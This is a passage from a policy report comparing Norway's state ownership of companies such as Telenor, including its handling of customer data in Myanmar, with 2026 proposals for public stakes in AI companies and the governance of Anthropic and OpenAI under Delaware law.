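An official on the board would almost certainly have known more, because directors approve large acquisitions and can compare the results with the plans they approved. But the official might not have objected. Directors whom the owners had chosen for their commercial experience saw the same papers and let the expansion continue. The main problem was poor judgement about oil and gas prices, which a civil servant has no obvious advantage in judging.

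### Customer data in Myanmar

The Myanmar case shows in the most detail what an owner ministry learns through owner dialogue, because the Storting committee made the trade ministry account for it. Most of the facts are in two letters from the trade minister, Cecilie Myrseth: Nærings- og fiskeridepartementet's *Spørsmål fra Kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar* (2025) and *Telenors virksomhet i Myanmar* (2026).

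Telenor won a mobile licence in Myanmar in 2013 and started operating there in 2014, during what looked like a transition to democracy. Its board and executives decided to enter the country on commercial grounds. The ministry discussed Myanmar with them at every quarterly meeting in 2013 and 2014. The topics included human rights, corruption, land rights and the authorities' access to the network, so officials had identified the main danger early. But Telenor did not show the ministry the assessments behind its decision. At meetings in November and December 2020, nobody raised the possibility of a coup.

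Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Over the next 14 months, the ministry had several dozen meetings and other contacts with Telenor about the country.

| Date | What was public | What the ministry heard or asked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Telenor announces that it can no longer publish the orders it receives from the authorities | The minister asks about Telenor's longer-term options and refers to the state's expectations |
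| May–June 2021 | Telenor writes off the whole value of its Myanmar business | Telenor describes growing pressure to activate surveillance equipment; the ministry asks whether customer data can be deleted |
| July 2021 | A Danish news site reports that the regime is forcing Telenor to share addresses and call records; Telenor announces a sale to M1 Group of Lebanon | Telenor has not confirmed to the ministry that it is handing over data |
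| Autumn 2021 | Telenor explains that staying would mean activating the surveillance equipment | The ministry asks about switching off the network, deleting data and alternatives to a sale |
| February 2022 | The Norwegian press reports more than 200 requests for user data | Telenor tells the ministry, in general terms, that it has complied with orders to hand over data |
| 25 March 2022 | The sale goes through | The ministry has given no instruction |

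Journalists reported the data sharing about seven months before Telenor confirmed it to its largest owner. The real gap may be somewhat smaller because, as Myrseth pointed out, the ministry's notes are summaries, and officials and the company may have discussed things that nobody wrote down. Telenor had also said soon after the coup that it had to obey any orders it received, though it could not comment on specific ones. Officials therefore had good reason to suspect the data sharing in early 2021, a year before Telenor confirmed it.

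The authorities in Myanmar made the sale conditional on M1 Group taking a local partner. The partner, Shwe Byain Phyu, was to end up with 80 per cent of the company that bought Telenor's business. Telenor said that it had taken no part in the talks between M1 Group and the partner, and that its consultants had found no international sanctions against the partner. The United States imposed sanctions on Shwe Byain Phyu about two years later.

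### Why the ministry left the decision to Telenor

The ministry first cited the usual division of roles between owner and board, and added that the state owned no shares directly in the subsidiary that ran the network in Myanmar. It therefore held that approving or rejecting the company's choices was not its role. When asked what demands it had made after the coup, it replied that the state does not make "demands" of companies but has expectations.

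The ministry also gave a more specific reason for not ordering Telenor to delete the customer data. Telenor had 742 employees in Myanmar at the time of the coup. The company said that soldiers with machine guns came to its offices, that employees received death threats, and that breaking the regime's orders could lead to life imprisonment or execution. The ministry concluded that ordering Telenor to defy the regime would have conflicted with company law and the state's own principles, and might have made the state liable for abuses against the staff.

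The argument about liability is strong, because such an instruction from Oslo would have put other people's lives at risk. The argument about company law is persuasive only for an order this extreme, since a majority of the shareholders may normally instruct the board. It does not rule out a milder step, such as using the state's majority to require the board to disclose the risk assessments behind the sale. Myanmar's law made some of this material secret, and disclosing it openly could have endangered people. But the ministry relied entirely on what Telenor chose to tell it about the most serious human rights problem in its portfolio.

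An official on Telenor's board would probably have known more about the sale than the ministry did, because directors could ask for the company's assessments of staying, selling or closing down, while the ministry heard only descriptions of them. The official would have learned less about individual handovers of data. Telenor Myanmar assessed these locally, and sharing the assessments was a serious crime under Myanmar's secrecy law, so the parent company's directors may not have seen them either. A civil servant on the board would also have shared responsibility for decisions that the police are now investigating.

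### The Storting asks for the records

In October 2025 the Storting committee sent the government detailed questions about Myanmar. Myrseth answered them but refused to hand over records of the owner dialogue, and she refused again after the committee opened a formal case on 16 December. She argued that the Storting had already received the main points, partly in a confidential annex to a letter from the prime minister, and that companies would stop speaking openly with the ministry if they expected the committee to learn what they said.

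Myrseth also noted that large long-term private shareholders, unlike the state, have direct representation on company boards. This helps explain why the ministry is so careful to keep the owner dialogue confidential. The dialogue is the state's main source of confidential information about a company like Telenor, and the ministry does not want to damage it. But the confidentiality also prevents the committee from checking for itself how hard the ministry pressed the company.

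Myrseth acknowledged that the Office of the Auditor General can read the ministry's records. In April 2026 the committee asked the office to investigate, according to Digi.no's *Listhaug ber regjeringen svare etter Telenor-siktelse*. The committee's chair, Per-Willy Amundsen, belongs to the opposition Progress Party, but newsinenglish.no (2026) observed that the earlier Conservative-led government had been just as protective of Telenor.

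The courts and the police may establish more than the Storting has. The main steps so far have been these:

- In December 2025 Norway's contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business completed its review of a complaint that the Dutch research centre SOMO had brought on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar. Telenor (2025) disagreed with several of its conclusions, while noting that it had placed the main responsibility on the military regime.
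- In April 2026 a Swedish non-profit organisation filed a class action for Telenor's former customers. A Norwegian district court admitted it in September. Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reported that it covers at least 1,253 people and claims at least NOK 130 million. Telenor denies liability and appealed against the admission in October, according to Cedar News' *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (2026).
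- On 15 September 2026 the police searched Telenor's headquarters. The national criminal investigation service suspects the company of complicity in crimes against humanity, because its subsidiary repeatedly gave customers' traffic data to the regime. The police security service suspects it of breaking sanctions law by including surveillance equipment in the sale without a permit.

The police have formally charged the company under both headings, which in Norway is a step short of an indictment, but have not charged any individuals, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken*. *Telenor siktet for mulig medvirkning til forbrytelse mot menneskeheten* (Røst, 2026) notes that the foreign ministry had itself reported Telenor to the police. One ministry, as shareholder, was keeping its talks with the company confidential while another asked the police to investigate it. This is roughly how Norway's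 separation of the state's roles is supposed to work. It also means that the police can obtain facts that the owner could not or did not demand.

### What the Auditor General found in 2025

Outsiders cannot learn from the state's ownership report whether the trade ministry thinks a company like Telenor behaves responsibly. The Auditor General criticised this omission in an annual report on state ownership published on 27 November 2025 (Riksrevisjonen, 2025).

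The state sets expectations for its companies in 13 areas, including human rights, climate and risk management. For two years, the ownership report contained a table in which the companies rated their own performance. In the second table, 50 companies said they met the expectations only partly or to a small extent in at least one of the four weakest areas. The auditors asked ten ministries what they had done about the low ratings. The ministries described meetings and seminars, but several, including the trade ministry, did not say how well they thought the companies were doing. The next report, published in June 2025, did not include the table. The trade ministry said companies had interpreted the answers differently, which made the table misleading in places.

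Telenor illustrates the weakness of self-assessment. In the spring of 2024, while the complaint about Myanmar was still pending, it admitted to falling partly short on nature and ecosystems but, unlike some other companies, reported no shortcomings in responsible business or risk management. The public could not tell whether the ministry agreed with this assessment.

The auditors rated the lack of information "not satisfactory", the mildest of their three grades of criticism. Myrseth rejected the finding. She wrote that the auditors had asked ministries how they followed up their companies, but had then criticised what the ministries published without giving them a chance to comment on it during the audit. She said her ministry assesses every company thoroughly and uses the results in its discussions with the companies. Publishing a "report card", she argued, could damage those discussions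 and reduce the value of the state's shares, for example if the ministry announced that a listed company had no clear strategy.

Myrseth's argument is reasonable for listed companies, whose share prices could react to the state's opinion, but much weaker for a theatre or a health authority that the state owns outright. The other ministers who replied were less combative. Sigrun Aasland, the minister for research and higher education, agreed that openness mattered, while the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, mainly pointed out that nobody had required ministries to publish their assessments. Myrseth accepted that the ownership report could include more factual information about results in some areas.

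The auditors gave the same grade to the ministries' internal guidelines on acting as owners. The trade ministry used one general set for 27 companies and had not changed it since 2017, before Equinor's losses became public and before the coup in Myanmar. The health ministry's guidelines for the four regional health authorities dated from 2008. One of these authorities had since introduced the record system Helseplattformen. Nobody had reported the system's known faults to higher levels before a large hospital began using it. The trade ministry replied that its ownership policy is general but that it adapts its work to each company.

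The Storting committee, including its members from the governing Labour Party, agreed with both ratings. Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Riksrevisjonens årlige rapport* concluded that the ministries had not met the white paper's aim of setting clear expectations for companies. This was a slightly odd reason, because the auditors had complained that the ministries did not tell the public whether companies met the state's expectations. The auditors had reproduced those expectations at length and had not called them unclear.

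## What powers would the 2026 proposals for public stakes in AI companies give the government?

Two American proposals from 2026 would make the government a part-owner of AI companies so that the public shares in their profits, but they would give it very different amounts of control. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give a federal fund half of every large AI company, along with as many board seats as those shares could win. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, which would carry little power on their own.

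### Which companies the Sanders bill would cover

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. A company would owe the bill's levy once it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill defines AI business broadly, including large data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and the development, distribution or sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A chipmaker that had never trained a model would therefore owe the levy on the same terms as OpenAI or Anthropic.

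A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, and the levy would apply only to the AI part. For example, an online retailer that also ran large AI data centres would have to turn them into a separate company and could not keep shares in it, because no entity with a business outside AI may hold a covered company. Read literally, this rule could also force out corporate investors that have financed AI developers.

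### One third of the shares or half

Sanders describes the levy as a one-time 50 per cent tax paid in stock. For a company with 100 shares, this could mean issuing 50 new shares to the fund, which would then own one third of the company (50 of 150 shares), or issuing 100, which would give the fund half (100 of 200).

The bill's wording supports the second reading. The Treasury must hold 50 per cent of all shares immediately after the company pays, and the company must pay entirely in new shares, even if its own rules do not allow it to issue that many. Existing owners would keep their shares, but the stake of a founder with 20 of the original 100 would fall from 20 to 10 per cent.

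The table applies the Norwegian voting thresholds to both readings, and to a third case that could arise from the bill's penalty for underpayment.

| New shares on top of the original 100 | Fund's share of the votes | What the fund could do if every other owner voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3% | Nothing alone, since the others would have exactly the two thirds needed to change the articles |
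| 100 | 50% | Block changes to the articles, mergers and new share issues; tie the vote on directors and instructions |
| 150 | 60% | Also elect and remove the shareholders' directors, and instruct the board within legal limits |

If private owners held 100 shares in a company, 50 new shares would leave the fund one share short of a blocking minority. With 100 new shares, the fund would usually have a working majority, since it would outvote the private owners if even one of their shares went unvoted. If they cast no more than 50 of their 100 votes, the fund would have at least two thirds of the votes cast and could rewrite the articles. A company that paid too little would owe extra shares, calculated as if the levy were 60 per cent, which could give the fund an outright majority.

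Founders could not protect themselves with shares that carry extra votes, because the fund would receive half of each class. Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each, for a total of 190 votes. The fund would get 90 new ordinary shares and 10 new founders' shares, giving it 190 votes, half of the new total. If it received 100 ordinary shares instead, it would have only 100 of 290 votes.

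The fund would also keep its half when the company issued new shares, because the company would owe it one share for every new share that went to an employee or investor. The bill has no rule to stop the fund's stake from rising. If the fund held 100 of 200 shares and the company bought back 10 from private owners, the fund would hold 100 of 190, or 52.6 per cent. In Norway, Equinor prevents this by regularly redeeming state shares.

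### Who would vote the shares, and for what

The fund would sit in the Treasury, but a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage it and vote its shares. The president would appoint the seven commissioners with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. Five seats would be for people with particular backgrounds: labour, the management of large funds, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security.

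The two leaders must consult senior committee members from both parties about the five specialist seats, but not about the chair and vice-chair. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* is therefore generous in calling the lists bipartisan, though the bill does limit each party to four commissioners. Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

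The Commission would have to manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The list does not include return on investment, which is the Norwegian state's main goal in its commercial companies. The Commission would also have to publish every vote at least quarterly and report each year on significant positions taken on company boards, leaving out confidential business information. Norwegian ministries disclose less about their owner dialogue.

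The fund's promised payments could still make returns very important. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and plans to pay out 5 per cent of this, or $350 billion, each year, which is a little over $1,000 per person. Under the bill, these payments must not require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends instead, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year, because private owners would receive the other half. By comparison, the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts projected AI investment in the United States at nearly $600 billion for the whole of 2026. The Commission would have to press companies for very large dividends, sell shares after all, or disappoint people who expected a cheque.

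### Do the board seats remain in the bill?

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article published shortly before his bill, Sanders promised the government "an equal representation on each company's board". The bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, also provides for board seats, although its official summary and his office's press release mention only voting shares. It requires the Commission to choose representatives and use its votes to get them elected "in the largest number" that the fund's shares allow.

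A fund with half of a company's shares may be able to fill more than half of the board seats that shareholders elect. In a Norwegian company without a corporate assembly, it could fill all of them if a few private owners missed the shareholders' meeting. Under other election rules, it might fill fewer.

The bill bars commissioners from sitting on the boards themselves, but a later clause on disclosure refers to "each commissioner serving on the board", which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. The bill does not exclude the Commission's staff or other civil servants, so the Commission could put the officials who manage the shares on the boards, as Finland did at Fortum.

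These representatives would have to advance the Commission's five goals, even where this conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other owners. Norwegian directors, by contrast, must put the company first. If representatives on an AI developer's board voted to delay a profitable model because they thought it unsafe, private investors might lose a great deal of money, but they could not challenge the decision on the ground that it put public safety first. Norway and Denmark keep officials off boards partly because an official there would have loyalties to both the state and the company. The bill would resolve that conflict by giving the government's goals priority.

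The board seats would probably matter more than the voting shares. Sanders's office expects the Commission to use its shares to block harmful decisions, but without board seats the fund, like a Norwegian ministry, could usually only remove directors after a bad release. With seats, its representatives could read the plans beforehand and vote on whatever came to the board. The bill doesn't say whether they could show those plans to the Commission, so the Commission might still know less than the representatives.

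The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027. If it did pass, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### OpenAI's 5 per cent

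When the Financial Times reported OpenAI's idea of a 5 per cent public stake on 2 July, it was unclear whether other American AI companies would agree to give similar stakes. Reuters, whose article BNN Bloomberg published as *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), could not immediately verify the report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants Americans to get more of AI's future gains. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested less generous motives, such as winning over President Trump or securing government contracts.

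The White House had released no details of its discussions as of July, the Congressional Research Service found, so it was unclear whether a stake would include votes or a board seat. If the government received only ordinary voting shares, it would be in roughly the position of a Norwegian ministry, but with far fewer votes. Under Norwegian law, a 5 per cent stake would let it demand an extraordinary meeting of a public limited company, but it could not elect a director or block a merger without other shareholders' support. The 5 per cent figure is slightly ambiguous, because if a company with 100 shares issued five more to the government, the government would own only 4.8 per cent, just too little to demand such a meeting.

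The shares would give the government almost no say in how the company was run, but they would be worth a lot of money. Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. At that valuation, 5 per cent would be worth $150 billion. Axios added that such a stake would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. A regulator deciding whether to delay a new model would then be working for a government that stood to lose money from the delay.

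A 5 per cent stake would not have given the government the power to delay a model's release or restrict access to it. The government had just influenced two major releases without owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. In late June OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request. Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because of a government order to keep the technology from foreign nationals. The government lifted these restrictions on 30 June.

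Other deals by the Trump administration show that a government can attach much stronger rights to a small holding. *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of such deals, traces them to the golden share the government acquired in U.S. Steel as a condition of its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. By June 2026 the administration had taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, some of them by converting loans into shares. Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026) put the number at 40 in November and called the stakes bids for control. If an agreement with OpenAI followed the U.S. Steel example, the size of the government's stake would be a poor measure of its power.

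### Stakes that share wealth and stakes that give oversight

In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, a November analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. A stake can do one without the other. A golden share can give a government a veto and almost no income, while non-voting shares and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, can provide a financial return but no veto. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* suggests that governments could take small holdings of non-voting shares or warrants in AI companies that benefit from public computing power, defence contracts or energy support.

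The Sanders bill aims both to share AI companies' wealth with the public and to give the government a say in their decisions. Based on what is publicly known, OpenAI's offer would mainly share wealth. Chinese government investments in AI companies often come with certain decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service. The British government launched a £500 million venture fund in 2026 to support AI start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI, but the Congressional Research Service mentions no comparable rights.

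### The dispute over public ownership

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues against the Sanders bill that a government with representatives on the boards of several competing AI companies could end up coordinating them. American antitrust law generally prohibits one person from being a director of two competitors, but the Commission could send different people with the same goals to each board. The bill forbids the Commission to coordinate rivals' competitive conduct, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this.

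The objection is a good one, and it also raises a problem for people who want the fund to make AI safer. Sanders has said that Americans must be able to slow AI down. A company that delays a dangerous model alone may lose customers to a rival, so the fund would want several companies to delay together, which would probably count as coordinating competitors. The fund could therefore slow companies only one at a time unless the ban failed, in which case the critics would be right about competition.

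Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* objects instead that public ownership gives companies more influence over the government. It cites Norway's sovereign wealth fund, whose large holdings in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener. It prefers to share AI's profits through taxation. Sanders cites the same fund as a success because it turned oil income into public wealth. The two claims are compatible, since a fund can make a country rich without changing how companies behave. The Norwegian ministries' direct holdings are a closer test of voting control, and at Equinor the state has repeatedly declined to use its two thirds of the votes to change the company's climate policy. The cheques promised in the American plan would increase the risk of corporate influence, because every voter would have a personal interest in the value of AI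 companies.

Supporters reply that the critics overlook the benefits of public ownership for democracy, which *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) calls "civic dividends". Tech Policy Press makes a related case for a limited stake, arguing that AI companies are asking for trust in systems that may shape courts, schools and national security, and that the companies' own assurances are no longer enough. This is a reasonable argument for giving the public a say, but it applies much less to non-voting shares, the mildest option that Tech Policy Press proposes. Those shares would bring in money but leave the public relying on the same assurances.

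## Would a shareholders' meeting carry the same power in an American AI company?

A shareholders' meeting would carry much less power in an American AI company. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets a majority of shareholders replace directors but not give them orders. Ordinary shareholders at these two companies mostly lack even the power to replace directors, because a trust elects four of Anthropic's seven and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's.

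### Delaware leaves management to the board

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, a company's business is "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". Norwegian law also gives management to the board, but unlike Delaware law, it ranks the shareholders' meeting above the board, which is why a Norwegian minister with a majority can issue an instruction.

In 1989, the publisher Time had agreed to merge with Warner when Paramount made a rival cash offer for Time that many Time shareholders would probably have preferred. Time's directors restructured the Warner deal so that it no longer needed a shareholder vote, and the Delaware courts let them. The courts reasoned that directors who manage a company have no general duty to follow the wishes of the holders of a majority of its shares.

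Suppose a government held 51 per cent of the votes in an AI developer and wanted to delay a new model. Under Norwegian company law, the shareholders' meeting could order the delay. In Delaware the same resolution would only be a request, so the government would have to elect different directors and hope they agreed. The new directors would still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole.

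Shareholders can try to get around this by changing the company's rules. A Delaware company's rules are set out in its certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter, and its more detailed bylaws. Shareholders can amend the bylaws without the board's consent, but in a 2008 case about the software company CA, the Delaware Supreme Court held that bylaws may regulate the board's decision-making process but not dictate its decisions. A bylaw could probably require two thirds of the directors to approve each major release, but it could not ban a particular release.

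Two exceptions matter for a government that is still negotiating its stake. Section 141(a) allows the charter to give some of the board's powers to someone else. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has also let a company promise a shareholder by contract not to take certain actions without that shareholder's approval. Delaware added this provision after a court struck down most of a similar contract between the investment bank Moelis and its founder. Both exceptions depend on the company's agreement, so a government would want to negotiate for them before it buys shares.

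### What shareholders can decide

The table compares the ordinary rules. A Delaware charter can change many of them.

| Decision | Norway | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the board | A majority can, within legal limits | Shareholders cannot, unless the charter lets them |
| Elect directors | The candidates with the most votes win, though the meeting may decide in advance to vote again if nobody gets a majority; employees may fill up to a third of the seats, and a few companies have a corporate assembly | The candidates with the most votes win; employees have no right to seats |
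| Remove directors | At any time, without a reason | Majority of all votes, without a reason; if directors serve staggered terms, normally only for misconduct or another serious cause |
| Change the articles or charter | Two thirds of the votes; owners can propose the change | The board must propose it; then a majority of all votes |
| Merge the company | Two thirds of the votes | The board must approve it; then usually a majority of all votes |
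| Set the dividend | The meeting, up to the amount the board accepts | The board alone |
| Call an extra meeting | Holders of 5 per cent of a public company | Only the board, unless the charter or bylaws let others do so |
| Decide without a meeting | Private companies, if all owners agree | As many votes as a full meeting would need, in writing, unless the charter forbids it |
| Obtain information | Questions at the meeting; a majority can order disclosure or an investigation | Any shareholder can inspect certain records for a proper purpose |

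A majority shareholder in a Delaware company can sometimes act faster than one in a Norwegian company. If the charter allows written consent, a shareholder with 51 per cent could replace the board in a day by signing a document, whereas a Norwegian ministry would have to wait two or three weeks to replace the board of a listed company. Many listed American companies forbid written consent for this reason. Many also let shareholders call a special meeting only if they hold a minimum stake, often between 10 and 25 per cent. A shareholder who can do neither must wait for the annual meeting, which a court can order if the company has not held one for 13 months.

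Majority shareholders have less power to change a company's charter in Delaware than in Norway. With 67 per cent of the votes, the Norwegian state can rewrite the articles over the board's objections. In Delaware even 90 per cent is not enough on its own, because the board has to propose a change to the charter before shareholders can vote on it. An owner with that many votes would normally replace the board first.

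Delaware's ordinary rules don't provide the blocking minority that Norwegian governments value so highly. A merger needs more than half of all the votes that could be cast. If a government with 34 per cent opposed a merger, it could still pass with the support of about 76 per cent of the remaining shares. The government would often be able to block it anyway because many small shareholders don't vote, but it couldn't rely on this.

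Shareholders can also make advisory proposals, for example that a company publish its safety tests. Federal securities rules have long required listed companies to put many such proposals to a vote, even when the proposer holds only a few thousand dollars' worth of shares. Boards may ignore the result but are often reluctant to defy a clear majority. In October 2025 Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to make non-binding proposals. At Equinor, by contrast, the Norwegian state could have turned several of the climate proposals it rejected into binding instructions.

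Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company, can also sue if they think the directors have failed to do so. A government with 5 per cent of OpenAI could therefore sue. It would probably lose unless the directors had a conflict of interest or had plainly failed to inform themselves, because the law otherwise protects any balance that a reasonable person might have struck.

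### Which records a shareholder can see

A small shareholder has a stronger right to information in Delaware than in Norway, where owners cannot demand the board's papers. Section 220 lets any shareholder of a Delaware company inspect its records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing.

The state legislature narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The law also lists the records they can normally get, including the charter, the annual accounts, the minutes of board and committee meetings, and the material directors received in connection with their decisions. Before 2025, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over executives' emails too. A court can now order further records only if the shareholder shows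 a compelling need and strong evidence that they are essential.

If a government with 5 per cent of the shares suspected that an AI developer had released a model despite alarming test results, it could ask for the papers the board saw before the release. The company could insist on confidentiality, or refuse and make the government go to court. More seriously, formal board papers do not contain what executives never told the board. Telenor's board learned of the corruption warning about three years after executives did, so its papers from before then would not have mentioned it.

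The same 2025 law narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder, a status that leads courts to examine a shareholder's dealings with the company more strictly. Someone with less than a third of the votes no longer qualifies unless they have the right to choose most of the board. This would usually help a government that was both a minor shareholder and a large customer, since its contracts with the company would attract less suspicion. It would also help a founder or a cloud provider in the same position, which would leave other shareholders, including the government, with less protection.

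### How shares with extra votes empty a large stake

All these powers depend on votes, and many American technology companies do not give every share the same number. Suppose a company's founders hold 10 million shares with 20 votes each, and investors hold 90 million with one vote each. If a government bought 34 million of the investors' shares, it would own more than a third of the company but have less than 12 per cent of the votes. The founders would have 69 per cent of the votes with a tenth of the shares. The Sanders bill would avoid this by giving its public fund half of every class of shares.

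Such arrangements used to be fairly rare. In 2025, 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported these figures, which come from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Large investors have fought such arrangements for years. But investors in technology companies have not obviously suffered. Ritter found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class slightly trailed.

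Anthropic went further when it listed its shares in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the listing, its seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share that always carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote. The share gives them no claim on profits. New shares do not dilute its voting power, and the founders would keep the share even if they gave away nearly all their other stock.

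The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each and together hold the remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote. A government that owned half of them would have just under 25 per cent. Even if it bought all of them, including the founders', it could not outvote the Class F share. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic warned investors they would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

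These votes would count in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the Class A shares. The Class F share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. But Anthropic's board would then switch to staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. New owners could replace only about a third of the directors at each annual election, and most seats would still belong to the trust.

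Some of Anthropic's largest owners have no general vote. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reported from the final prospectus that Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the stock after the listing and Google 13.4 per cent. Both hold Class N shares, which carry the same right to profits as Class A shares but normally no vote. Anthropic also put Class N shares worth about 5 per cent of the company, or roughly $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which will make charitable donations. OpenAI has reportedly suggested that governments receive a stake of about the same size. On the terms of Anthropic's Class N shares, that stake would be very valuable but would normally give governments no vote at the shareholders' meeting.

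Amazon and Google still have some power over Anthropic. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have contracts governing when it can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, but he gives no evidence that any supplier has used such terms to pressure it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, owns a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The share has no expiry date, no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters. Zinner found that the trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats, so it can fill only three on its own. The founders in practice choose the other three directors through their Class F share.

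The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), which draws on the filing. They can advise executives and choose who supervises them. Their position is close to that of a Norwegian ministry in a company with other owners, except that a ministry with a majority could also issue instructions.

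The trustees also choose their own successors, by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. They must notify the board's nominating committee in advance. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so the committee doesn't have to consist only of independent directors. KSL reported that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee. The founders therefore get early warning of new trustees. They can't veto a choice through this process, but trustees who want a good relationship with the company may well listen to objections.

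The trust receives notice too. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also provided for consulting the trust about changes to the policy. The trustees could not forbid a transfer they disliked. They would have to persuade the directors they had elected to stop it, or replace those directors in time.

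For several months in 2026, the trust lacked a working majority on the board. One of the directors it had elected resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, loops found. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. There is no sign that the vacancy changed a decision, but the trustees let their main power lapse during preparations for the largest share sale in history. A ministry that is slow to find directors can make the same mistake.

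The arrangement is difficult to change, but when the company set up the trust in 2023, it included "failsafe" provisions that let large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

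The listing added another group, employees other than the founders, who receive Class E shares that vote only on certain matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the registration document that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic defends this kind of flexibility as a way to adapt if circumstances change. It has also tried to limit the damage if the Class T share falls into the wrong hands, since directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. The power to overrule the trust still limits it. Employees hold valuable stock, so in a dispute over delaying a profitable model, the two groups that could overrule the trustees would both have money at stake.

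Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four members at the time of the listing were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them became known for work on AI safety. The trustees could compensate by electing directors with that expertise, but in October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both have experience supervising large organisations, but neither specialises in how AI models fail.

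The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's head of global affairs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But the Norwegian state can impose a waiting period on officials who move to outside jobs, and a similar rule would help the trust show that its members are independent.

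Anthropic deserves credit for keeping this structure when it went public. It raised well over $100 billion without giving the buyers a majority of the general vote or any say over four of the directors. It has done a good deal to protect the board from investors who want faster profits, but it gives the trust much less protection from the founders, who run the company, know far more about it than the trustees do, and have a majority of every general vote.

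### The OpenAI Foundation
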